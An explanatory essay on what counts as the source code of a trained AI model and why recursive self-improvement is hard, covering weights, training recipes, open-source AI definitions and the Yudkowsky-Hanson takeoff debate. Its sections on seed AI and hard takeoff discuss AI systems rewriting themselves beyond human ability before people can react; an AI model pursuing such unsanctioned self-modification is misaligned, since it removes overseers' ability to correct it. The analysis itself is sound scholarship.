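# What counts as the source code of a modern AI system, and why it is hard for a large trained model to improve itself

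## The parts of a modern AI system and the question of which part to improve

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could improve itself, or build a better successor, and that each improvement would help to produce the next. Early writers on the subject pictured a computer program that reads its own source code, the text its programmers typed, and rewrites it line by line. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, doesn't fit this picture well, because it is a short program together with a huge list of numbers that were set by an automatic process called training, not typed by a programmer. So it is not obvious what such a system would rewrite to improve itself. A few hundred lines of code are easy to read and change, but a trillion unlabelled numbers are hard to interpret and hard to change.

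### Weights, architecture and gradient descent

In *microgpt* (2026), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy presented a single 200-line Python file that trains and runs a very small GPT, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. The program learns from a list of about 32,000 first names and then generates new ones. It has a counterpart to nearly every part of a full-size language model, and the quantities are small enough to count.

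The program treats a name as a string of tokens, the units in which a language model handles text. Here there are 27 tokens: the 26 letters and a marker for the beginning or end of a name. (Full-size models use about 100,000 tokens, which are pieces of words.) Given the letters so far, the network computes the probability that each of the 27 tokens comes next.

It does this by arithmetic on its weights, or parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training sets and that determine what the network does. Karpathy's network has 4,192 weights. When a letter comes in, the program looks up 16 weights that stand for the letter and 16 that stand for its position, and adds the two lists. The result goes through a series of matrix multiplications, in which every output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$, where the $w_{ij}$ are weights. Some of these multiplications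 make up the attention block, the only place where the network takes in information from earlier letters. Others make up a block that works on each position separately. The last multiplication gives 27 scores, which a fixed formula turns into probabilities. The two look-up tables contain 688 of the weights, the attention block 1,024, the block after it 2,048 and the output multiplication 432.

This fixed plan of calculations is the architecture. It settles which weight multiplies what. It leaves the value of every weight open.

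The weights start as small random numbers, and at that stage the program guesses no better than chance. Gradient descent improves them. For each position in a name the program measures its error, or loss, as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A confident and correct guess has a loss of 0, while blind guessing among 27 tokens has a loss of $\log 27$, about 3.3. The program averages the loss over the name and then works out, for every weight, how much that average would change if the weight went up slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Karpathy's toy case is $L = ab + a$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. Raise $a$ by 0.001 and $L$ rises by about 0.004, so the gradient for $a$ is 4; for $b$ it is 2. To bring $L$ down, one lowers both numbers, and $a$ by more than $b$. In its plain form the method moves every weight a small step against its own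 gradient,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and then goes on to the next name. (Karpathy uses a refinement, Adam, which adapts the step to each weight's recent gradients.)

Training on 1,000 names takes about a minute on a laptop and lowers the loss from about 3.3 to about 2.37. The program then generates invented names such as "karai" and "vialan", as well as existing ones such as "anna". What it has learned about names is stored in its 4,192 weights, which Karpathy calls "the knowledge of the model". For example, no line of the file contains a rule that names seldom have three consonants in a row. If the list of names is replaced with a list of cities, the same 200 lines produce a generator of city names.

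### A model of realistic size

A hypothetical model with 1 trillion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, will serve as a running example. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes, which fit on an ordinary hard disk. At about 4 bytes per token, the training text takes up about 60 terabytes, 30 times as much as the weights.

These figures are round but realistic. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Both models use only some of their weights to process each token. R1 uses 37 billion, and K3 uses 104 billion according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 519 billion weights trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text, which is about 19 tokens per weight, compared with 15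 in the running example.

The program has grown much less than the weights. Karpathy wrote in a comment at the top of the *microgpt* file, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." In his accompanying essay, he lists the changes in a commercial model (better data, larger tokens, graphics processors in place of plain Python, more and wider layers, and several newer components) and maintains that none of them alters the core algorithm. Two hundred lines of code take up roughly 10 kilobytes, and the weights of the trillion-weight model take up about 200 million times as much.

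The word "just" may understate the importance of efficiency, though. The work of training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. If Karpathy's file gets through 1,000 short names in a minute with 4,192 weights, then at the same rate the trillion-weight model would take about a trillion years to train, so without greater efficiency it could not exist in practice. Karpathy also warns that a wrong setting at full scale can waste millions of dollars of computing. The code of a usable system is also longer than 200 lines. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another of Karpathy's projects, a complete ChatGPT-style system with a web interface that costs about $100 to train. Its code runs to around 8,000 lines, which is still short enough for one programmer to read.

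An AI system can rewrite code of this sort. According to the notes *Meeting 6*, a participant named Emmett had an automated agent, Aster, revise the microgpt file over eight rounds, which cut its memory use from 80 megabytes to 35. The changes seem to have been mainly optimisations that left the algorithm as it was. The revised file still trains a network of the same shape on the same names, so this small example of self-rewriting code leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, and there is no reason to expect more plausible names from the model.

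### Data, fine-tuning and the scaffold

The training recipe comes between the code and the weights. It consists of the architecture, training code, data selection and settings used to produce the weights. Data belongs in the recipe because it determines what the weights contain, as the example of the cities shows. For a large model, engineers remove duplicates from the text, filter it for quality and mix subjects in chosen proportions.

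The first long round of training produces a model that continues documents, so it is as likely to follow a question with more questions as to answer it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks, turns the model into an assistant. Engineers continue gradient descent with sample conversations in place of web pages. They may then have the model write answers, score them, and train it to make high-scoring answers more likely, which is called reinforcement learning. Both stages make small changes to the same weights.

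A trained model by itself only turns text into more text. It keeps nothing from one conversation to the next and cannot open a file. Ordinary software around the model adds prompts that describe its task, a searchable memory, tools such as a web browser, and a control loop that returns the results to the model for its next step. This software is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the whole system at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, with $\theta$ for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold. They leave out the contents of the current task, which can change the system's behaviour a good deal but usually disappear when the task ends, and so rarely produce a lasting improvement.

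### Recursive self-improvement, seed AI and brain emulation

A system can get better with practice without improving itself recursively. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires that the system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version both for its tasks and for further improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a sharper test, which is whether the change the system has kept alters how it produces the next one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) agrees that repeated optimisation alone is not enough. Gradient descent in Karpathy's file improves the weights 1,000 times, but every step follows the same rule, and better weights do not improve that rule.

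A seed AI is a hypothetical program that understands its own source code and rewrites it to become more capable. Its designers would write a modest first version, and the program would make the later improvements itself. The idea assumes that the system's abilities come from source code it can read.

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. It would also be software that one could copy and pause. But its abilities would lie in an enormous number of connection strengths set by a lifetime of learning rather than by an engineer. In this respect, a large language model is more like the emulation than the seed AI.

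### Four kinds of self-improvement

The phrase "an AI that improves itself" can describe at least four different acts, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

1. Editing one's own weights. The system picks out some of its trillion numbers and works out new values for them by analysis or reasoning: a direct weight edit. Of the four acts this comes nearest to a program rewriting its source code, if the weights are the source code. It also demands the most understanding, since the numbers carry no names or comments. Ren and colleagues blame part of the slow progress of earlier self-improving systems on having to search "vast, low-level spaces of assembly-like code or raw synaptic weights".
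2. Training oneself further. The system writes or selects training examples, and gradient descent changes the weights. Zhou and colleagues cite SEAL, a method in which a language model generates its own training material and learns, from how well the retrained model performs, to generate better material. The system chooses the lesson and need not understand a single weight.
3. Rewriting one's scaffold. The weights stay as they are, and the system edits the prompts, tools or control code around them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own program and keeps an archive of the versions it has tested, belongs here. This looks most like the old picture, because the thing that changes really is code. Ren and colleagues describe such changes as typically faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights.
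4. Designing a successor. The system does the work of an AI researcher: it devises a new training recipe, and the recipe yields a new model, whose weights may start again from random numbers. The mathematician I. J. Good had machines that design better machines in mind when he wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Strictly speaking the old system has not improved itself at all, and nothing obliges the successor to inherit one of its weights. The pace depends on the generation time, the time that one full round from a system to its improved successor takes.

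A single experiment can change both the scaffold and the weights. *RSI-Env* (2026) follows a system that starts with a score of 82.0% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The system first edits its scaffold, the readable text around the frozen model, and reaches 85.0%. With the edited scaffold, it then puts together 48 training examples and trains new weights on them, which raises the score to 88.0%. Both steps add three points, but the first gain comes from editing text and the second from further training. The sequence by itself doesn't establish that the first step helped with the second. For that, one would want to know how well the system would have made the 48 examples with its original scaffold. *SIA* (2026) also combines scaffold edits with weight updates and treats them as separate ways to improve a system, which seems right.

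To become more capable in general, a system would have to improve its core, which could be the code, the weights, the recipe or the scaffold. Which one it is depends largely on how much of the system's ability comes from a general algorithm, a compact method of learning or reasoning that it applies to any subject, and how much comes from learned content, the knowledge, skills and habits that learning has stored. In Karpathy's file the two seem easy to separate, with the algorithm in 200 lines of code and the learned content in 4,192 numbers. They may be harder to separate in a model with a trillion weights, because training could have stored general methods of reasoning in the weights along with the facts.

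The other question is how hard a large trained model is to improve. A seed AI would read its own code, while a brain emulation would have to work with a tangled structure that nobody designed. A trained model may be as hard to improve as the emulated brain, or it may be much easier because its makers can compute exact gradients and repeat the training recipe.

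## What could be called the source code

Whether an AI system could rewrite its own source code depends on which of its files count as source code. The free-software movement settled this question for ordinary software long ago, because a licence to change a program is of little use if the publisher provides only a file that nobody can work with. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* quote the Open Source Definition's rule that source code "must be the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". The GNU General Public License, the best-known free-software licence, defines source code in nearly the same words.

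Under this rule, whether a file counts as source code depends on how people use it, whatever its format. A tool can turn readable code into equivalent code with one-letter names and no comments. The output is still valid code, but it isn't the source, because no programmer would edit it if the original were available. By the same reasoning, a list of a trillion numbers would be source code if the people who wanted to change the system chose to edit the list.

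### Four candidate answers

Some people who expect AI systems to improve themselves hold that the training recipe is the source code and the weights are compiled output. They count four kinds of code as source: the code that defines the architecture, the code that collects the data, the code that trains the network, and the scaffold, which is the code that puts the trained network to use. People can read all of this code, and people or, lately, AI systems wrote it. This view also removes an apparent obstacle to self-improvement, because a system wouldn't have to understand its own weights, just as a programmer doesn't have to understand the machine code a compiler produces. It would only have to be a good programmer and run the training again. Under the preferred-form rule, this view works well for an engineer planning next year's model but poorly for someone who wants to make a finished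 model more polite, because that person would almost never restart training from random numbers.

Karpathy emphasized data in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In traditional software, a programmer writes every instruction. In what he called Software 2.0, people state a goal, such as agreement with a set of labelled examples, and supply an architecture as a rough skeleton, and a search by gradient descent fills in the details. He therefore counted the dataset and the architecture together as the source code, and wrote that training "compiles the dataset into the binary". As evidence, he observed that architectures and training systems were becoming standardized, so teams spent most of their labour collecting, cleaning and labelling examples. When a network failed on some rare case, the team added more examples of that case and left the code alone. He also imagined a counterpart to GitHub, the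 site where programmers share code, in which every recorded change would be a change to the labels.

This passes the preferred-form test for the systems Karpathy had in mind, such as image classifiers with a few million weights, which a team can retrain whenever it likes. It fits a large language model less well. Most of the 60 terabytes of text in the running example came from people who were not trying to program anything, and nobody can look up the paragraph that makes the model good at chess problems. Karpathy is also inconsistent, because in the same essay he describes the weights as the "human unfriendly language" in which Software 2.0 is written, which would make them the code and not the binary.

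The third answer is that the weights are the program. A trained model behaves exactly the same after its makers delete the training data, and people fine-tune it by changing the weights. In *Training data access*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant denies that a trained model is "even analogous to binary code", because its mathematical operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. But every instruction in a binary is exactly defined too, so this doesn't distinguish weights from binaries. *Explain why freedom matters here*, a comment on the unofficial machine-learning policy of some Debian developers, argues instead that models "aren't source code" because they are hard or impossible to analyse directly. Both sides have a point, since people constantly modify weights but do so without reading them, which hardly ever happens with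 ordinary source code.

The preferred form may also depend on who is doing the modifying. Karpathy reported in 2017 that coding directly in weights was "kind of hard (I tried)", but *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes frontier language models that write the weights of small game-playing networks directly. From a description of the game and its source code, a model decides what each unit of the network should compute, then chooses weights that make it do so, some as large as 1,000 so that the units act as on/off switches. This shows that a form too awkward for a human programmer can be workable for a machine. It doesn't show that a language model could edit its own weights in the same way, because a trained network comes without an explanation of what each part does.

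The last answer is that the source is the code, data, settings, weights and scaffold together. This almost certainly passes the test, because anyone who has all the parts has the preferred form for making changes, whichever part that is. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know which part to improve. It makes more sense as a rule about what a developer should publish, which is where it has had the most influence.

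### The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over data

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which applies the preferred-form rule to machine learning. A developer who wants to call a system open source must release the weights, the complete code for training and running it (including the data-filtering code and the settings), and "data information". The data information must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can find or buy the parts that are available. The developer may withhold data it cannot legally share. The same requirements apply to someone who releases only weights and wants to call those open source.

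The Initiative explains the gap with the example of medical AI, where privacy law often forbids hospitals from sharing the records a model was trained on. It also rejects the claim that training data is source code, arguing that data matters for studying a model but that practitioners don't necessarily use it to modify one. It cites volunteer groups who judged the code for training and data processing more important for modification than the data. Their judgment doesn't establish what engineers do, but the everyday practice of fine-tuning suggests the same conclusion. In a trial of the definition, the volunteers passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. They failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, although anyone can download the weights of these models.

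The critics also want the training data. According to the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024), a machine-learning application is free only if its software is free and its training data and related scripts give users the same freedoms. FOSS Force (2025) quotes the Foundation as saying that it would call a system nonfree if its medical training data were withheld, but that the system might be ethically excusable if users could train it further or retrain it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, had already asked in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* for the free release of everything needed to create a system for AI-assisted programming.

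The Free Software Foundation doesn't claim that data is source code either. In its slides for the 2025 meeting of FOSDEM, a conference of free-software developers, it states that the parts of a machine-learning system that aren't software have no equivalent of source code. The two organisations disagree instead about which modifications a user should be able to make. Someone who only wants to fine-tune a model needs the weights and the training code. The Foundation also wants users to be able to retrain the model from scratch, and a description of the data is a poor substitute for the data when doing that.

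There are other reasons to want it. A company could train a model to speak well of its advertisers, and an outsider with only the weights would struggle to find the bias, let alone trace it. A critic of an early draft of the definition demonstrated a different problem in *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*. He trained a network of 5 million weights to memorise and reproduce the 1994 source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and released the network under a far more permissive licence than the kernel's. By his reading, the model complied fully with draft 0.0.8. In this unusual case the weights literally contain source code, since the network prints it on request.

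Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, has come closest to turning the demand for data into a rule. In April 2025, one of its developers proposed barring any model that comes without its original training data or training program from "main", the section of the archive reserved for free software (*General Resolution*, 2025). According to Debian's background notes, such a model may still satisfy the Open Source AI Definition. One of the main objections, according to a reply on the project's mailing list (2025), was the cost and difficulty of hosting the raw data. The objection has some force, since the data for a single model can take up 60 terabytes. The proposer later withdrew the resolution.

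By the autumn of 2026 neither side had given way. In February a Debian developer resubmitted his counter-proposal from the previous year to the project's other developers. In August the project voted to let contributors use language models in their own work and to hold them responsible for the result, but Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) left open whether a model needs its data to count as free. In March the Free Software Foundation urged Anthropic to give users the complete training inputs along with the model, the settings and the code, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*.

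### How training differs from compiling

Two of the four answers rest on a comparison with compilers, the programs that translate source code into the machine instructions of a binary. The comparison is useful but inaccurate in several ways.

The most obvious difference between a training recipe and ordinary source code is the time and hardware needed to test a change. A programmer can change a line, compile the program and test it dozens of times a day. Training a trillion-weight model occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, so engineers try out changes on small models and hope that the benefit carries over to the large one. This is a difference of scale, since Karpathy's toy network trains quickly and a very large program can take hours to compile. Slow training makes the recipe awkward to work with, but the recipe is still the source code.

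Compiling is also repeatable. The Open Source Initiative contrasts the Linux kernel, whose binary anyone can reliably rebuild from its source code, with language models, whose training even their creators find hard to replicate. A different random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) leads to different weights. Fixing the seed is enough to make a toy program on one machine repeatable, but at full scale, many processors add numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. Computers round after every addition, so the order affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ comes out as 0 and $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ as 1. These tiny differences can grow over a long training run.

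Two training runs can produce models of about equal quality whose weights have nothing in common when compared number by number. Karpathy's network computes 64 intermediate numbers in the block that works on each position separately. Reordering those numbers, and moving the weights that lead into and out of them to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. There are $64!$ such orderings, about $10^{89}$, and the random start determines which one a run ends up near. So if an engineer works out that weight number 3,017 should be slightly larger, the correction applies only to that particular set of weights. It is meaningless after the next training run, whereas a corrected line of source code stays corrected however many times the program is compiled.

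A deeper difference is that a reader can predict much less about a model from its dataset than about a program from its source code. A correct compiler adds nothing to what the program does, so a patient reader could in principle predict the binary's behaviour from the source. Karpathy's list of names doesn't include "karai" or indicate whether it is an acceptable name. That depends on how the trained network generalises, which people find out by running it. Someone who had read all 15 trillion tokens in the running example would still not know how well the model would do in a law exam.

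The training code also serves as both compiler and source. Open-source rules don't require programmers to publish the compiler, because compilers follow standards and are usually interchangeable. The Open Source Initiative does require the training code, on the ground that machine learning has no such standard. If so, the "compiler" is part of the source, and changing it can produce a better model from the same data. Karpathy, by contrast, called the dataset the source on the assumption that training systems were becoming interchangeable.

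Fine-tuning is the difference that most weakens the first answer. Programmers seldom patch a binary when they have the source, because changing the source and recompiling is easier and safer. But even a company that owns the entire recipe for a model fine-tunes the weights it already has, and thousands of outsiders adapt published weights without ever seeing the original data. By the preferred-form rule, that makes weights much more like source code than any binary is. But the weights aren't enough by themselves, because fine-tuning also requires training code and new examples. The person doing it edits the examples, and gradient descent edits the weights.

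Decompilers turn a binary back into readable code. They can't restore the comments or most of the names, but they recover the logic, and security researchers use them routinely. No comparable tool turns a trillion weights back into a readable program or into the dataset they came from, apart from passages the model has memorised, as with the Linux kernel. A system with only its weights therefore could not recover its own source code from them.

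### A literal compiler for weights

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the comparison is almost exact. The system is designed for "fuzzy functions", the paper's term for small tasks that are easy to describe but hard to capture in rules, such as deciding whether an email needs an answer today. A developer writes the description in English, a compiler turns it into a set of weights, and a small language model runs the result on the developer's own computer.

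The compiler consists of two language models with 4 billion weights each. One of them, which the researchers left untrained, restates the description cleanly and adds a few sample inputs and outputs. The other reads both texts and produces an adapter, a set of additions to the weights of the small model that will do the work. That small model, the interpreter, has 0.6 billion weights, and they never change. An adapter of this type (called a LoRA) adds to a weight matrix $W$ the product of two thin matrices,

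$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only 64 columns and $A$ only 64 rows. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, this means 128,000 new numbers in place of a million. The compiler doesn't invent even these one by one. It has 64 template matrices for each type of layer and chooses how much of each to mix in, $A = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \alpha_n A_n$, and likewise for $B$. One function comes to about 38.5 million weights, in a file of 23 megabytes.

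The compiler learned to do this through gradient descent. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to write 10 million examples, each with a description, an input and the right output. For each example, the compiler produced an adapter, the interpreter used it on the input, and the error in the output was passed back through the unchanged interpreter to adjust the compiler. On descriptions that were absent from training, the interpreter gave exactly the right answer 73.8% of the time. With an ordinary prompt and no adapter, it scored 9.8%, and Qwen3-32B, which has over 50 times as many weights, scored 68.7%. Fine-tuning the interpreter on all the tasks at once, with the same data and training budget, gave a score of 58.4%.

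Those figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because the test descriptions came from the same generator as the training descriptions. On 1,618 descriptions submitted by real users, the system scored 50.7%, slightly below Qwen3-32B's 51.9%. gpt-oss-20B, an open model smaller than Qwen3-32B, scored 85.5% on the main test with ordinary prompting. The system's advantage over ordinary code seems real. In another test, a model wrote Python functions for 100 of the descriptions, and each function was tried on four inputs. For 33 descriptions, the Python failed on all four inputs, and the compiled weights were right on 63.6% of those inputs.

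Compilation takes 2.33 seconds. A developer who dislikes the result changes the English text and compiles again, and has no reason to touch the 38.5 million numbers. By the preferred-form rule, the description is therefore the source code and the weights are the binary, which agrees with the first two answers. The average description is under a kilobyte, about 30,000 times smaller than the adapter. A C compiler that mistranslated a quarter of all programs would be useless, but this one is still useful because the alternative for such tasks is often no program at all. The email function's ability to judge urgency comes mostly from the compiler and the interpreter, which are themselves trained models with no English source. The comparison therefore holds for the adapter, but only because the system moves the difficulty into the compiler.

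Even here, more work on a finished binary improves it. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) fine-tunes the fast compiler's adapter for 100 steps on examples that larger models write for that one function. On a set of difficult descriptions for which the fast compiler had produced no exact matches, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 83.6%, with another language model judging whether each answer was correct in substance. The time to build a function rose from 3.5 seconds to 50.9. The developer still edits only the description, so the description remains the source code, and the gain comes from gradient descent on the weights.

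### Three changes to one model

The preferred form depends on the change someone wants to make. Suppose the trillion-weight model from the running example names the wrong prime minister for a country because the election took place after its training. An engineer who followed the compiler analogy literally would correct every relevant page in the 60 terabytes of text and train the model again. That would cost millions of dollars and change many unrelated answers. In practice, the engineer would put the new name in the prompt or a searchable memory, or change the weights by fine-tuning or a direct edit. For a single fact, then, the source code is the scaffold or the weights. But if the data stays the same, the next model trained with the same recipe will make the same mistake.

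To teach the model a new programming language, an engineer wants the existing weights, the training code and several thousand good examples. The original data is mostly unnecessary, although mixing some of it in can keep the model from losing older skills. The engineer writes and revises only the new examples, so Karpathy's answer holds for the added skill, while the third answer holds for the existing model. If the skill is narrow enough, an adapter in a separate file may do, leaving the original weights unchanged.

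An engineer would make learning more efficient by changing only the training code. A better update rule, for example, might take ten lines of code and let a model reach the same quality after 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The finished model would not benefit, because the old rule produced its weights. The improvement would appear only in the next training run. For this change the recipe is the source code, largely as in the first answer, and a system that made such changes would be much like the seed AI that early writers described, except that it would have to wait for new weights.

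A language model can also learn from its prompt, without gradient descent. If a prompt explains an invented word and uses it twice, the model can often use the word correctly in the next sentence, although none of its weights have changed. Training produced the method the model uses to do this and stored it in the weights, so an engineer who wanted to improve that method wouldn't find it in the training code.

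## Arguments about whether the general algorithm or the learned content matters more

People who argued early on that AI could improve itself assumed that a mind runs on general algorithms in readable code, separate from its knowledge, and that better algorithms would make it much more capable. Some critics argue that ability depends mostly on learned content, so a better algorithm would help less than expected. Others accept that algorithms matter but deny that a trained neural network could access its own.

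### The seed AI argument

According to the *Seed AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. In a 1999 mailing-list message, he wrote that a seed AI would rewrite its architecture as well as its code, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build better hardware with nanotechnology.

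Yudkowsky expected engineers to know in detail how the first version worked. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set an early goal of producing a single "choreographed" thought, whose every step the designers would have planned in advance. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described a mind as many specialised, interdependent processes, with five levels of organisation: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. His general algorithm was therefore something that people would design part by part, rather than one short formula. In a 2002 mailing-list reply, he guessed that general intelligence would take about 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, making it improve itself would take 10%, and making it "Friendly", his word for safe and well-meaning, would take the other 10%. Self-improvement seemed to need little further work because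 the hardest part, a design that people understood, would already exist.

His blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, of 1 December 2008, gives an example. Suppose an AI stores and retrieves its memories with algorithm X, and is asked to invent a better one. The AI treats this like any other problem, but once it has the answer, it can install the new algorithm in itself and have a better memory for every later problem. Humans have invented writing and science, which improved what they know and how they investigate things, but they have never been able to replace the algorithm their brains use for memory.

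Together with his later writings, these texts give an argument with five premises:

1. General algorithms account for much of a mind's ability, so a better algorithm improves performance on nearly every subject.
2. An AI can understand its own algorithms and redesign them.
3. The redesigned system is better at redesigning itself than the old one was.
4. Each round of redesign gains enough to make the next one possible, up to a level far above human ability.
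5. A round takes little time and few resources that the AI doesn't already have.

If all five premises hold, an AI that passes some threshold will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before people can react, which Yudkowsky calls a hard takeoff. Premise 2, about self-understanding, distinguishes a seed AI from other technologies that help to improve themselves. It is also the premise that trained weights make most doubtful.

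By the end of 2008, Yudkowsky had made that premise more demanding. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that an AI would have to be able to rewrite not only its source code but also *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, because only a system that can do AI theory can take over the whole process that produced the AI. This version combines the ability to read and repair one's own mind with the ability to design minds, and a system may have one without the other. Human AI researchers, for example, have some ability to design minds but almost none to read and repair their own.

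Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explained the premise about gains (4) by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron leads on average to $k$ further neutrons, so the reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For an AI, $k$ stands for the return on intelligence used to improve intelligence. If returns are only logarithmic, a million units of work on itself might yield $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.81551$ units of improvement. Adding those units to the original million raises the yield only to 13.81552, so the improvement soon stops.

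The same comparison illustrates the premise about time (5). The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a $k$ of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few neutrons came out late. With the same $k$ and no delay, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A self-improving AI could likewise have good returns and still grow slowly if each round includes a long wait.

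### Getting started, and the compiler that compiles itself

Some objections apply even to a program that can read all of its code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, discusses the Catch-22 that a system may need greater-than-human ability to start improving itself, when self-improvement was supposed to provide that ability. J. Storrs Hall, in a 2007 analysis of self-improving AI, examined a similar doubt called the bootstrap fallacy. By then, programs meant to learn and improve without limit had failed for half a century.

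Yudkowsky agreed in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a new AI would stall almost at once if left alone, but he expected its designers to use their own knowledge to improve it until it could make large improvements without them. This seems a good reply, since the AI need not make the first improvements itself, but it implies a slower and more visible start. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that an AI dependent on human researchers at first would develop at a human pace, and that people might have years or decades of warning before it could rewrite a textbook.

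The writer Ted Chiang raised a different difficulty in a 2021 essay. Suppose an optimising compiler makes programs run twice as fast. The compiler is also a program, so it can compile itself and then run twice as fast. If it compiles itself again, the output is the same file, because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as the slower one. This counts against the premise that a redesigned system is better at redesigning (3), since the redesigned compiler works faster but has no new ways to improve programs.

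Yudkowsky had himself used the example of a self-optimising compiler in December 2008, and agreed that it improves only once. He compared it to a man with a salary of \$100,000 who buys a \$10,000 bond and spends the \$500 of interest every year. His total earnings after $t$ years rise from $100{,}000t$ to $100{,}500t$, which is still linear. To get exponential growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the interest. So Chiang's example shows that being able to rewrite its own code isn't enough for a system to improve itself recursively, and both men seem to accept that. It doesn't show that a system able to discover new optimisations would stop after one round. Still, many of the changes an AI could make to its own software are like the compiler's, such as the eight rounds of revision that reduced the memory use of Karpathy's file without changing the algorithm.

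### Hanson and the case for content

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog about where ability comes from. Hanson argued that most of it comes from a large stock of knowledge, tools and small innovations built up by many people, which no single clever algorithm can replace. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger summarise his position as "the power is in the culture". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, in the way that gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. According to Yudkowsky, who notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed this, Hanson also expected that no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and that the world economy as a whole would speed up, perhaps until it doubled in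 size every month to every year.

Hanson and Yudkowsky used Cyc as one of their test cases. In this project, Douglas Lenat's team spent decades typing in common-sense facts by hand. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that discovered new rules of thumb, including rules for finding other rules, and had concluded that such programs needed far more knowledge about the world. Hanson admired Cyc. Yudkowsky answered that facts without the right algorithms are like a tape recorder that plays back human words. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

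His main evidence for the importance of the algorithm came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and the brains of human ancestors grew roughly fivefold in five million years, yet humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. Four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human, but they can't do what a human can. This suggests a modest change in the brain's design can have huge effects. A defender of Hanson can reply that the important change was language, which let people pass on what they had learned. Humans 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but very little technology. Both observations seem correct, and they suggest that human ability needs both the algorithm and the content.

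A chess example in the same post is weaker evidence for the importance of the algorithm than Yudkowsky thought. He noted that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, searched through raw possibilities, while the world champion Garry Kasparov played much more efficiently by relying on the game's "compressed regularities". But Kasparov learned those regularities from years of study and thousands of games, so his advantage over the machine was largely learned content.

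The argument revived in October 2017, when DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple algorithm had overtaken in a few days what Go players had learned over many centuries, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson emphasised. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that a large gain there is weak evidence about a system that would need good methods for the whole range of human work. Soares and Bensinger quote Yudkowsky's verdict that "reality held a more extreme position than I did on the Yudkowsky-Hanson spectrum".

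AlphaGo Zero refutes one form of Hanson's claim, that a system must inherit its content from human culture or accumulate it slowly. But it supports the seed AI argument less than it first appears to. The program's skill was stored in the weights of a neural network, so it still depended on a great deal of learned content, even though it produced that content itself. Human engineers wrote the learning algorithm, which stayed the same throughout the three days of training. Self-play also works in Go because the rules determine who has won, and nobody has a comparable rule for good legal advice or a good scientific theory.

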